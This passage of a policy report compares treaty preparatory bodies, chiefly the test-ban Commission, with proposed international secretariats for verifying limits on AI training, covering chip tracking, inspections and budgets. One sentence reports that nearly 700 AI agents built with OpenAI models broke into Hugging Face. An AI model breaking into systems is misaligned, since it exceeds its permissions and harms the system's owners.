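Each of the four bodies was to continue until the permanent organization could take over, with no fixed closing date. In the chemical and seabed cases, however, the last ratification needed started a set waiting period that no single government could stop, and both treaties entered into force. This is a good reason to think that the entry rule matters more than anything the preparatory body does.

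Setting a deadline is not enough to bring a treaty into force. If the trade charter was not in force by 30 September 1949, the governments that had accepted it were supposed to consult on whether to bring it into force among themselves, but by then almost none had accepted it. Withdrawing benefits has a mixed record. The prospect of exclusion helped to bring the United States into the chemical weapons ban in 1997, but losing its provisional seat a year later did not bring it into the law of the sea convention.

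The four cases rule out the simplest versions of both arguments, since preparation did not save the trade charter or replace the chemical weapons ban. But they do not show how much each factor contributes, because the factors occur together. Governments chose the test ban's strict entry rule because they already distrusted one another, so the rule partly reflects the disagreement that keeps the Treaty out of force. American politics also played a large part in all four cases, so they are not independent.

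The selection of cases is also skewed because it leaves out the preparatory bodies for the United Nations, the World Health Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which finished within about two years and left little to debate. Including them would make preparation look more successful, though their members agreed on much more from the start.

The seabed and test-ban treaties are the most similar cases, since in both a preparatory body gave signatories useful benefits while the United States stayed out of the treaty. The seabed treaty entered into force under its 60-State rule, but the 44-State rule has kept the test-ban treaty from doing so. The United States has still not ratified either treaty.

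## AI bodies and proposals that would work before a binding treaty

Governments have not agreed on any treaty that limits how powerful AI systems may become, so no commission is preparing for one. Some international bodies test, study or discuss AI, but they have little money and almost no power. Researchers have proposed much stronger arrangements, none of which has been put into practice yet.

### What exists in late 2026

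| Body | Founding instrument | Members | Staff and money | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety and security institutes | Mission statement, November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at the launch | Each government pays for its own institute | Joint tests and shared methods |
| UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Support from the UN Secretariat | A yearly report |
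| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | The same resolution | All UN members | Support from the UN Secretariat | Discussion |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Agreement signed in July 2026 | 38 signatories | Shanghai headquarters, still being set up | Training, cooperation, work on common standards |
| US-China AI dialogue | Summit announcements, September 2026 | Two governments | No standing staff so far | Exchange of views, with an incident channel planned |

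The institutes in the network test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. Members have tested the same model together, partly to see how differences in method affect the results. But the network has no legal standing, China does not belong to it, and the institutes mostly depend on companies for access to unreleased models.

The UN panel reviews research instead of running tests. Its report may inform policy but not prescribe it, and its mandate excludes military AI. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Governments can discuss the findings at the Global Dialogue. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make a company or a government hand over information.

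### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only body in the table with a founding treaty. China proposed it in July 2025, but no country had formally announced it would join until the signing ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa were among the 29 countries that signed that day. Eight more, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July, the Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026) reported. No G7 or EU country was among the first 29, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*.

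Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization. Its first priority is training and technical help for developing countries. It will also match countries that want AI services with those that can supply them, and support the UN's work. The Russian government told Interfax (2026) that WAICO would also align technical standards and help different systems work together. Kazakhstan's official notice, which Zakon.kz (2026) published, limits the work to civilian AI.

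These tasks do not include inspections. Xinhua also reported that membership would place no unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development, which is hard to reconcile with preparing for a binding limit.

WAICO is in a similar position to the test-ban Commission, since governments have signed its treaty but it is not yet fully operating. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November. Three days later, the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify and that the organization had 38 founding members, and promised to get it running, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement the same month, the state broadcaster Vesti (2026) reported. Members have already met in Beijing for what Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls a first summit.

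The US government seems to regard WAICO as a competitor. According to reports in August, it planned to write to countries that had signed its "AI Opportunity Statement" and warn them against joining initiatives with incompatible requirements. China replied that it opposed forcing countries to take sides (Sajid, 2026, *China urges Indonesia to back global AI initiative amid US rivalry*). An AI secretariat that grew out of WAICO would therefore probably start without the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based.

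### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China announced their AI dialogue after President Xi's state visit in September 2026. Each government published its own account instead of signing a joint text, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue". Otherwise the accounts nearly match. The two governments will exchange views on risks and benefits, hold their next exchange by November, and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

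The White House gave no starting date for the channel. It also did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose, the Greek technology outlet InfoCom (2026) noted. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were setting up the channel and that he expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

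Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and China would each first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, breaking into computers in either country. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the talks to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

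Triolo also expected the channel to need its own technical staff, perhaps inside existing AI safety institutes. These staff would be the nearest thing to an AI secretariat between the two countries, although each government would probably employ its own people.

### What verifiers could measure

The UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, has published a brief called *Verification of Frontier AI*. The brief does not represent the UN's official position. According to the summary in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, verification would let outsiders confirm how a developer trained a system, what the system can do and whether the developer tested it properly.

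The brief's scientists think that methods for looking inside an AI model are still too weak to confirm its abilities. They consider some other facts easier to check in the near term:

- how much computing power a developer uses, and for what;
- where the computers are;
- where the training data came from;
- whether the developer followed safety procedures.

Computing power is one of the most promising things to monitor, because most leading models need large data centres filled with chips from a few manufacturers. Chips are physical objects, so they are harder to hide or copy than software. The scientists suggest starting by tracking computing power and later building verification devices into the chips. Governments would need to inspect these devices together to check that nobody had hidden a weakness or a spying function in them.

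*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works through the practical steps. Scher and Thiergart both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but they wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

Inspectors could start locating chips at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. A special chip could make most visits unnecessary by answering signals from servers around the world. The delay in each answer would show roughly how far the chip was from that server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location, so the method needs chips that resist tampering.

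It is harder to check that nobody is using known chips for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre keep a register of its work, and that a verifier repeat some of the jobs in another centre that both sides trust. The operator would then have to show that the unaccounted chip-hours were too few to complete a forbidden run. Another approach is to slow the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could still exchange enough data to answer users' questions, but not enough to train a model efficiently with other groups.

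They conclude that the vast majority of these methods need years of research. Researchers must start early on methods such as trusted data centres, chip tracking and secure devices attached to chips, although one such secure device might take less than two years to design and test. If an agreement came sooner, more intrusive inspections could often substitute for missing technology. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, also called for technical work to begin before an agreement.

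### The draft superintelligence treaty

In November 2025 MIRI researchers went further and drafted an agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It aims to stop the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities until developers can build it safely, which the researchers think could take decades.

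The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the draft's upper limit would forbid a new run of that size.

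Anyone who gathers the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep that computing power in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Sixteen of them working at half that speed would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. A group of chips small enough to escape monitoring could therefore do runs that need approval. The 16-chip rule works much better against prohibited runs, which would take such a group too long to be attractive.

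Governments would look for existing chips using supply records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The draft would also restrict research that makes AI more powerful without larger training runs, since limits on chips alone would not stop such research.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the proposed agreement, and could admit others. A technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification. Few States would have a say over changes, so that the agreement could adapt quickly. Under the CTBT, by contrast, a single State can veto an amendment.

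Scher and colleagues also set out steps governments could take now and stages leading up to the full agreement. They argue that leaders should have measures ready for when they decide to act, partly because monitoring will get harder as chips spread. They admit the political will does not yet exist.

### Other models and doubts

In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Jianyun Huang, an international lawyer at Sun Yat-sen University in China, argues for a strong WAICO. His main model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, because it both promotes and restrains a technology. But the agency's statute took years to negotiate, and disagreements among its members often block decisions, so he proposes starting with a general treaty and adding stricter obligations in later protocols as governments come to agree on them.

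Huang's proposal would avoid a long wait for a demanding treaty to enter into force, though the organization's first rules might have little effect. He would add separate bodies for sharing computing power and for evaluating the most advanced models, each with its own protocol and voting rules. His version of WAICO would set binding safety standards and monitor compliance, which goes far beyond the tasks its members have announced so far.

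The Business Times commentary takes the opposite view of WAICO, that it does not need authority to influence how countries use AI.

Some of the strongest advocates of an international agreement doubt that a standards body would help. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody yet knows how to make very advanced AI follow human values. They think it would be premature to set up an organization that approves superintelligent systems as safe, and that governments should first create one to prevent such systems from being built.

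Scher and Thiergart also consider a case in which an international agreement might not be needed for now. If the United States kept its lead through export controls on chips and protected its AI models from theft, domestic regulation could control the most advanced development in the short term. This arrangement depends on the American lead lasting, because China would not consent to it.

Others see little room for any new body between the two countries. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows. He still sees some value in the dialogue as a way for both governments to understand the risks.

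### Who uses the test ban as a model

The test ban plays little part in these proposals. Huang discusses the International Atomic Energy Agency, the bodies for civil aviation and telecommunications, the International Labour Organization and the physics laboratory CERN, but not the CTBTO. CADE's summary of the UN brief mentions arms control, finance and aviation as fields that rely on verification, but does not name a treaty body. ChinaTechNews.com compares the US-China incident channel to a nuclear hotline.

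Scher and Thiergart come closest to the argument made by supporters of the Group of Scientific Experts. They write that good verification could be a "catalyst for international agreements", as it has been before. But the 2017 study they cite, by Henrietta Toivanen, is about the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Scher and colleagues base their case for early preparation mainly on how fast AI is advancing.

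The International Atomic Energy Agency is a more obvious model for authors who want an organization with legal powers, because it already inspects nuclear sites under agreements in force. The Commission is a better model for developing and running a verification system before governments have accepted the rules. Few of these authors discuss who would employ the staff or pay for the work during that time.

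## What an AI secretariat could take from the Commission, and where the comparison fails

The Commission's founding resolution established who would employ and pay the staff before the Treaty entered into force. Governments that wanted an AI secretariat could start from the resolution's 22 paragraphs and keep much of the institutional wording. They would have to rewrite the rest, because the drafters of 1996 already had a finished treaty and expected it to enter into force soon.

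### Rewriting the 1996 text

| Function | What an AI version could keep | What it would have to write differently |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prepare so that checks work from the first day | Name the questions to answer, and set an amount of provisional work |
| Members | Every State that signs belongs | Start with a few States, and find a place for Taiwan |
| Legal standing | Status as an international organization that can make agreements | Declare the text binding, and secure immunities in every member State |
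| Cost shares | The UN scale, adjusted for membership | Cap the largest shares, and collect money in advance |
| Voting | Consensus first, then a vote after 24 hours | Require American and Chinese consent on the main decisions |
| Tasks | Manuals, model agreements, training, equipment tests | Revise the manuals every year, and protect company secrets from the start |
| Help with ratification | Legal advice for signatories that ask | Add a model law on company reporting and inspections |
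| Transfer and end date | Hand over assets, debts and functions to the permanent body | Set a fixed term, and decide who gets the assets if no treaty follows |

An AI agreement could avoid the Commission's dispute over how much provisional work is "necessary" by stating amounts, such as how many data centres the staff may visit each year.

Copying the Commission's membership rule would leave out Taiwan, because only States can join and China would not accept Taiwan's signature as that of a State. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips. The World Trade Organization admits separate customs territories, which allows both China and Taiwan to be members, and an AI text could use similar wording. The 1996 resolution, which CTBTO reproduces, also lets only nationals of signatories work for the Secretariat.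 An AI secretariat with the same rule could not hire many of the engineers who know the chips best.

The voting rule would cause trouble in a small body. In a body of ten States, seven could outvote the United States, China and one other, which neither power is likely to accept. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the two governments must agree on every new decision, and each can veto what the technical staff propose. The head of the staff could still change some limits immediately, for 30 days, if waiting posed a security risk. A preparatory body has no limits to change, but its head could use a similar power to correct a faulty test procedure.

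### An illustration: ten States and large training runs

No government has proposed the body described here. It is an invented example of how the pieces might fit together and what they might cost.

Suppose the United States, China, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, South Korea, the Netherlands, India and Canada sign an agreement to declare every training run on their territory above 10²⁵ operations and let international staff check the declarations. The EU's AI Act already uses that threshold to identify models that may pose the widest risks. The Netherlands matters because the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea matters because two of the three producers of the fast memory those chips need are South Korean.

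The Commission's 2025 budget of $139.3 million works out at about $410,000 for each of its 340 staff, including the cost of the stations. At the same rate, a body that grew from 20 to 60 people would cost about $49 million over three years:

| Year | Staff | Budget | Work | Test at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $8.2 million | Host agreement, declaration form, model agreement for visits | Joint count of chips in three volunteer data centres, one American and one Chinese |
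| 2 | 40 | $16.4 million | Trusted cluster of 256 chips, trials of chip location | Repeat of samples from declared training runs |
| 3 | 60 | $24.6 million | Inspector training, revised manual | Blind exercise in which an outside team hides a large run among permitted work |

The trusted cluster is a small data centre that all members accept as secure. At 2025 prices its chips would cost about $8 million, half of the second year's budget. At half speed, the chips could repeat 1% of a run of 10²⁵ operations in four and a half days.

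The ten members account for about 70% of the UN scale. Under the Commission's formula, the United States would pay 22/70 of the budget, or about 31%, and China about 29%. If members capped both at 25%, the other eight would pay about a quarter more. Scher and colleagues instead propose that only the governments on their proposed council pay, which at first would mean the United States and China alone.

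If the United States paid nothing in the second year, the body would lose about $5 million and probably could not buy the cluster. Members could avoid this by depositing their whole three-year share when they join. The American deposit would be about $15 million, half of what the United States owes the Commission for one year.

The cost per person is a crude guide to the AI body's budget. The body would have no stations to maintain, but chip engineers earn far more in industry than the UN's salary scales allow. Governments might have to lend staff and pay the difference.

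### When the agreement takes effect and who benefits before then

The ten governments could require all ten named States to ratify, as the test ban does with its 44, or accept any eight. Suppose each has a 90% chance of ratifying within five years, whatever the others do. The third rule in the table mixes the two approaches:

| Entry rule | Chance of taking effect within five years | Main weakness |
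|---|---|---|
| All ten named States | 35% | Any one of them can block it |
| Any eight of the ten | 93% | It may start without the United States or China |
| The United States, China and any five others | 81% | Either of the two can block it |

With 44 named States, the same odds give the agreement a less than 1% chance of taking effect. Real governments watch each other, so these figures only indicate how quickly naming States reduces the odds. The rule of eight also looks better than it is, because in about 15% of cases the agreement would take effect without one of the two countries that matter most. The mixed rule seems the best of the three for AI, but it would still depend on the US Senate.

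Governments would also have to decide what a State receives if it signs but does not ratify. They could follow the Commission and give every signatory the same data, posts and vote until the treaty enters into force. Or they could end these benefits after a set period, say three years from signature, for States that had not ratified. Such a deadline might not be enough to persuade the United States to ratify, since withdrawing benefits has had mixed results.

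AI gives governments a stronger reason to limit the benefits. Seismic recordings are not very secret, so the Commission loses little by sharing them with a State that has not ratified. Findings from a visit to a Chinese data centre would be valuable intelligence, and China would be very unlikely to allow the visit if the United States could read them without opening its own sites. Members could therefore agree that each government sees results from others only while it admits visitors itself.

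Scher and colleagues go much further and would deny AI chips to countries outside their agreement. That would give countries that import their chips a strong incentive to join, but little incentive to the United States, whose companies design most AI chips.

### A closer match in the years before 1996

The Commission began with a signed treaty that listed its 321 stations by country and place. Governments have not agreed on such a text for AI, so a secretariat founded now would have no list of sites and no treaty to help States ratify. It would be more like the Group of Scientific Experts after 1976. Such a body would need no legal standing or yearly dues, because governments would lend it scientists and equipment.

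Supporters can reply that research on verification does not need a treaty text. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the problem is the same whichever rules governments choose, because verifiers must find out which models, data and code a developer actually used, and can then run whatever tests the rules require. It is a working paper from the research organisation RAND that draws on 18 interviews with experts, and it has not been formally peer reviewed.

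AI experts could practise on ordinary training runs in university or commercial data centres, as seismologists did on earthquakes. They could also follow the example of the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested ways to measure each other's underground explosions. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the experiment as a case of cooperation between rivals.

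In 1974 the two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of such explosions, but they had not ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to measure them. After the experiment they negotiated new verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. The experiment took place between signature and ratification and involved only two governments, so it may be a better model for the United States and China than a worldwide network would be.

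### What other countries can see from abroad

A seismometer can record a banned explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but a satellite can at best record a building where banned computing might be taking place.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can find most data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that large need cooling plants that look unusually big for the building. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The estimate rests on one open analysis, in which a computer program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government that tried to hide its chips might conceal 10,000 or more.

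The importance of this gap depends on where governments set the limit. Published proposals would ban training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. If the chips work at half speed, a hidden site could reach those limits in the following times:

| Chips | Can satellites find the site? | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 4 months | 3 years | 317 years |
| 1,000 | Unlikely | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
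| 10,000 | Mostly, unless hidden | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Yes, and hard to hide | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP could work even if some small sites stayed hidden, but a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP could not. The test-ban network can also miss very small explosions. However, a weapons designer learns less from a very small explosion, while a small hidden data centre can do the same training run as a large one if it has enough time.

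Verifiers can narrow the gap by following the chips instead of looking for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the access they need. Five work without the suspected country's consent: satellite images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial records. Apart from whistleblowers, these mostly reveal buildings, purchases and power use. To learn what the chips are computing, a verifier usually needs to enter the data centre or rely on features built into the chips.

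This makes AI verification more like an audit than like the test-ban network. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a proposal for coordinating solar geoengineering, points out that most international regimes check figures that States report about themselves, whereas the test-ban network measures events directly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour before it happens.

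### Inspecting companies

The Commission deals mainly with governments and their scientific institutes. The chips and models that an AI secretariat would need to check belong mostly to companies, which guard their models and code closely. A government could sign an agreement on visits and still lack the legal power to make a company admit inspectors. Members would therefore need national laws before the first visit, and the secretariat could help by drafting a model law.

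Existing rules do not fill this gap. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, Britain and the United States have all relied on what developers report or volunteer. None has set up an independent technical check on how much computing power a training run used.

The chemical weapons ban shows that international inspectors can work in private plants. Some instruments proposed for those visits would give only a yes or no. A trusted cluster could do the same for AI, reporting only whether a sample matched the company's declaration. The 1996 resolution lists confidentiality as one item in an appendix of tasks. An equivalent text for AI would need to deal with it first, since companies would otherwise have good reason to resist every visit.

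Companies also have money at stake in the wording of the rules. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects them to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing a limit, whether or not the danger has gone. Members should probably consult companies on how to carry out a visit but keep them out of decisions on what counts as compliance.

One advantage for verifiers is that a few large companies own most of the leading chips. Agreements with them could cover much of the world's AI computing capacity faster than the Commission has been able to conclude agreements with 89 host States.

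### Which verification methods are ready

Ansari rates 20 methods that rely on hardware or on control of it, from ready to use to purely speculative. Baker and colleagues examine six layers of verification, including three that depend on people. The table combines their main findings:

| Method | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Ready | They take many staff and do not provide continuous monitoring |
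| Whistleblowers and interviews | Close to ready | Results depend on how loyal insiders are to the violator |
| Register of chips | Near-term | Governments must agree to track chips from the factory |
| Locating chips by signal delay | Near-term in software | Strong protection against tampering needs more research |
| Recognising training from power and network use | Ready with a cooperative operator | No systematic tests against deliberate deception |
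| Proof that a declared run took place | Research | Methods are not yet secure or efficient enough |
| Meters built into chips | Research | No working prototype |
| Joint approval of each run with shared cryptographic keys | Speculative | No prototype, and no rule for a member that fails to respond |

Some of the methods closest to ready are cheap. Ansari cites an estimate that a system for locating chips would need several dozen servers and less than $1 million over several years. But the meters and proofs that would suit a treaty best are among the least developed methods. Visits are the main exception, because they suit a treaty and need no new technology.

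Ansari made the ratings alone. They rely on published work, so secret projects may be further ahead. Scher and Thiergart had earlier thought that governments could limit the connections between groups of chips with minor changes to existing technology, but Ansari considers limits built into the chips speculative and expects only external limits on cluster size soon. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, using computers on different continents and ordinary internet speeds, so slow connections are a weaker safeguard than they seemed in 2024.

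Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about known data centres. They think inspectors with constant access, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic could prevent violations there, and that members could shut a site down if doubts remained. This judgement is technical and leaves out legal and commercial objections. Any government would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors switch off a data centre that its companies and army rely on.

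Limits on research would be harder to check than limits on chips. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), how hard they are to check depends on how much computing power researchers need to test ideas, how many people can do the work, and how much of it AI takes over. Inspectors can interview a small group of experts, but if AI systems do more of the work, there will probably be fewer people to interview.

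The first programme of an AI secretariat should therefore combine visits, which can start at once, with trials of the methods closest to being ready. Baker and colleagues call for pilot projects and for red teams, groups that try to defeat a method before governments depend on it. The third-year exercise in the illustration would serve that purpose. In its own field exercises, the Commission found faults that it would not have found by writing a manual.

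### Planning for a technology that changes within months

A one-kiloton explosion in a given rock shakes the ground as strongly today as it did in 1996, so no change in what they measure has made the Commission's stations obsolete. In AI, by contrast, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, by the end of a three-year programme, a run of 4 × 10²³ operations could reach the level that took 10²⁵ at the start. A hundred chips, which fit in one container, could finish that run in about six weeks.

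Hardware would take the longest. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop controls built into chips, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the work started in 2027, the controls would be widespread between 2032 and 2035. Ansari expects governments to lose their leverage over chip production between 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and developers learn to train models across scattered sites. These dates are rough, but a secretariat that took 30 years to get ready would probably be too late.

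Members could limit drift by giving the secretariat a three-year mandate that ends unless they renew it. Before each renewal vote, the staff would report which methods had passed their tests, and every member that had not ratified would have to state what it was waiting for. Under Ansari's timeline, the body would need two renewals to see the chip controls through.

Finke considers a similar deadline for the limits themselves, followed by a vote on extending them. Developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing large runs. That risk matters less for a preparatory body, because no limits would lapse with its mandate. The greater danger is that any large member could end the work by refusing to pay for another term. Yearly votes would give it more chances to do so, so a three-year term seems a reasonable compromise, especially if a two-thirds vote is enough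 to renew it.

The eventual treaty would also need a shorter notice period than the test ban, which requires six months' notice of withdrawal. Finke suggests four months, the shortest time in which a leading data centre has been built, because a member might want to leave if an outside country was about to catch up. Four months is short but not extraordinary, since more than a quarter of 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods no longer than that. If companies learned to build faster, members would have to shorten the period further or find another way to respond to an outside competitor.
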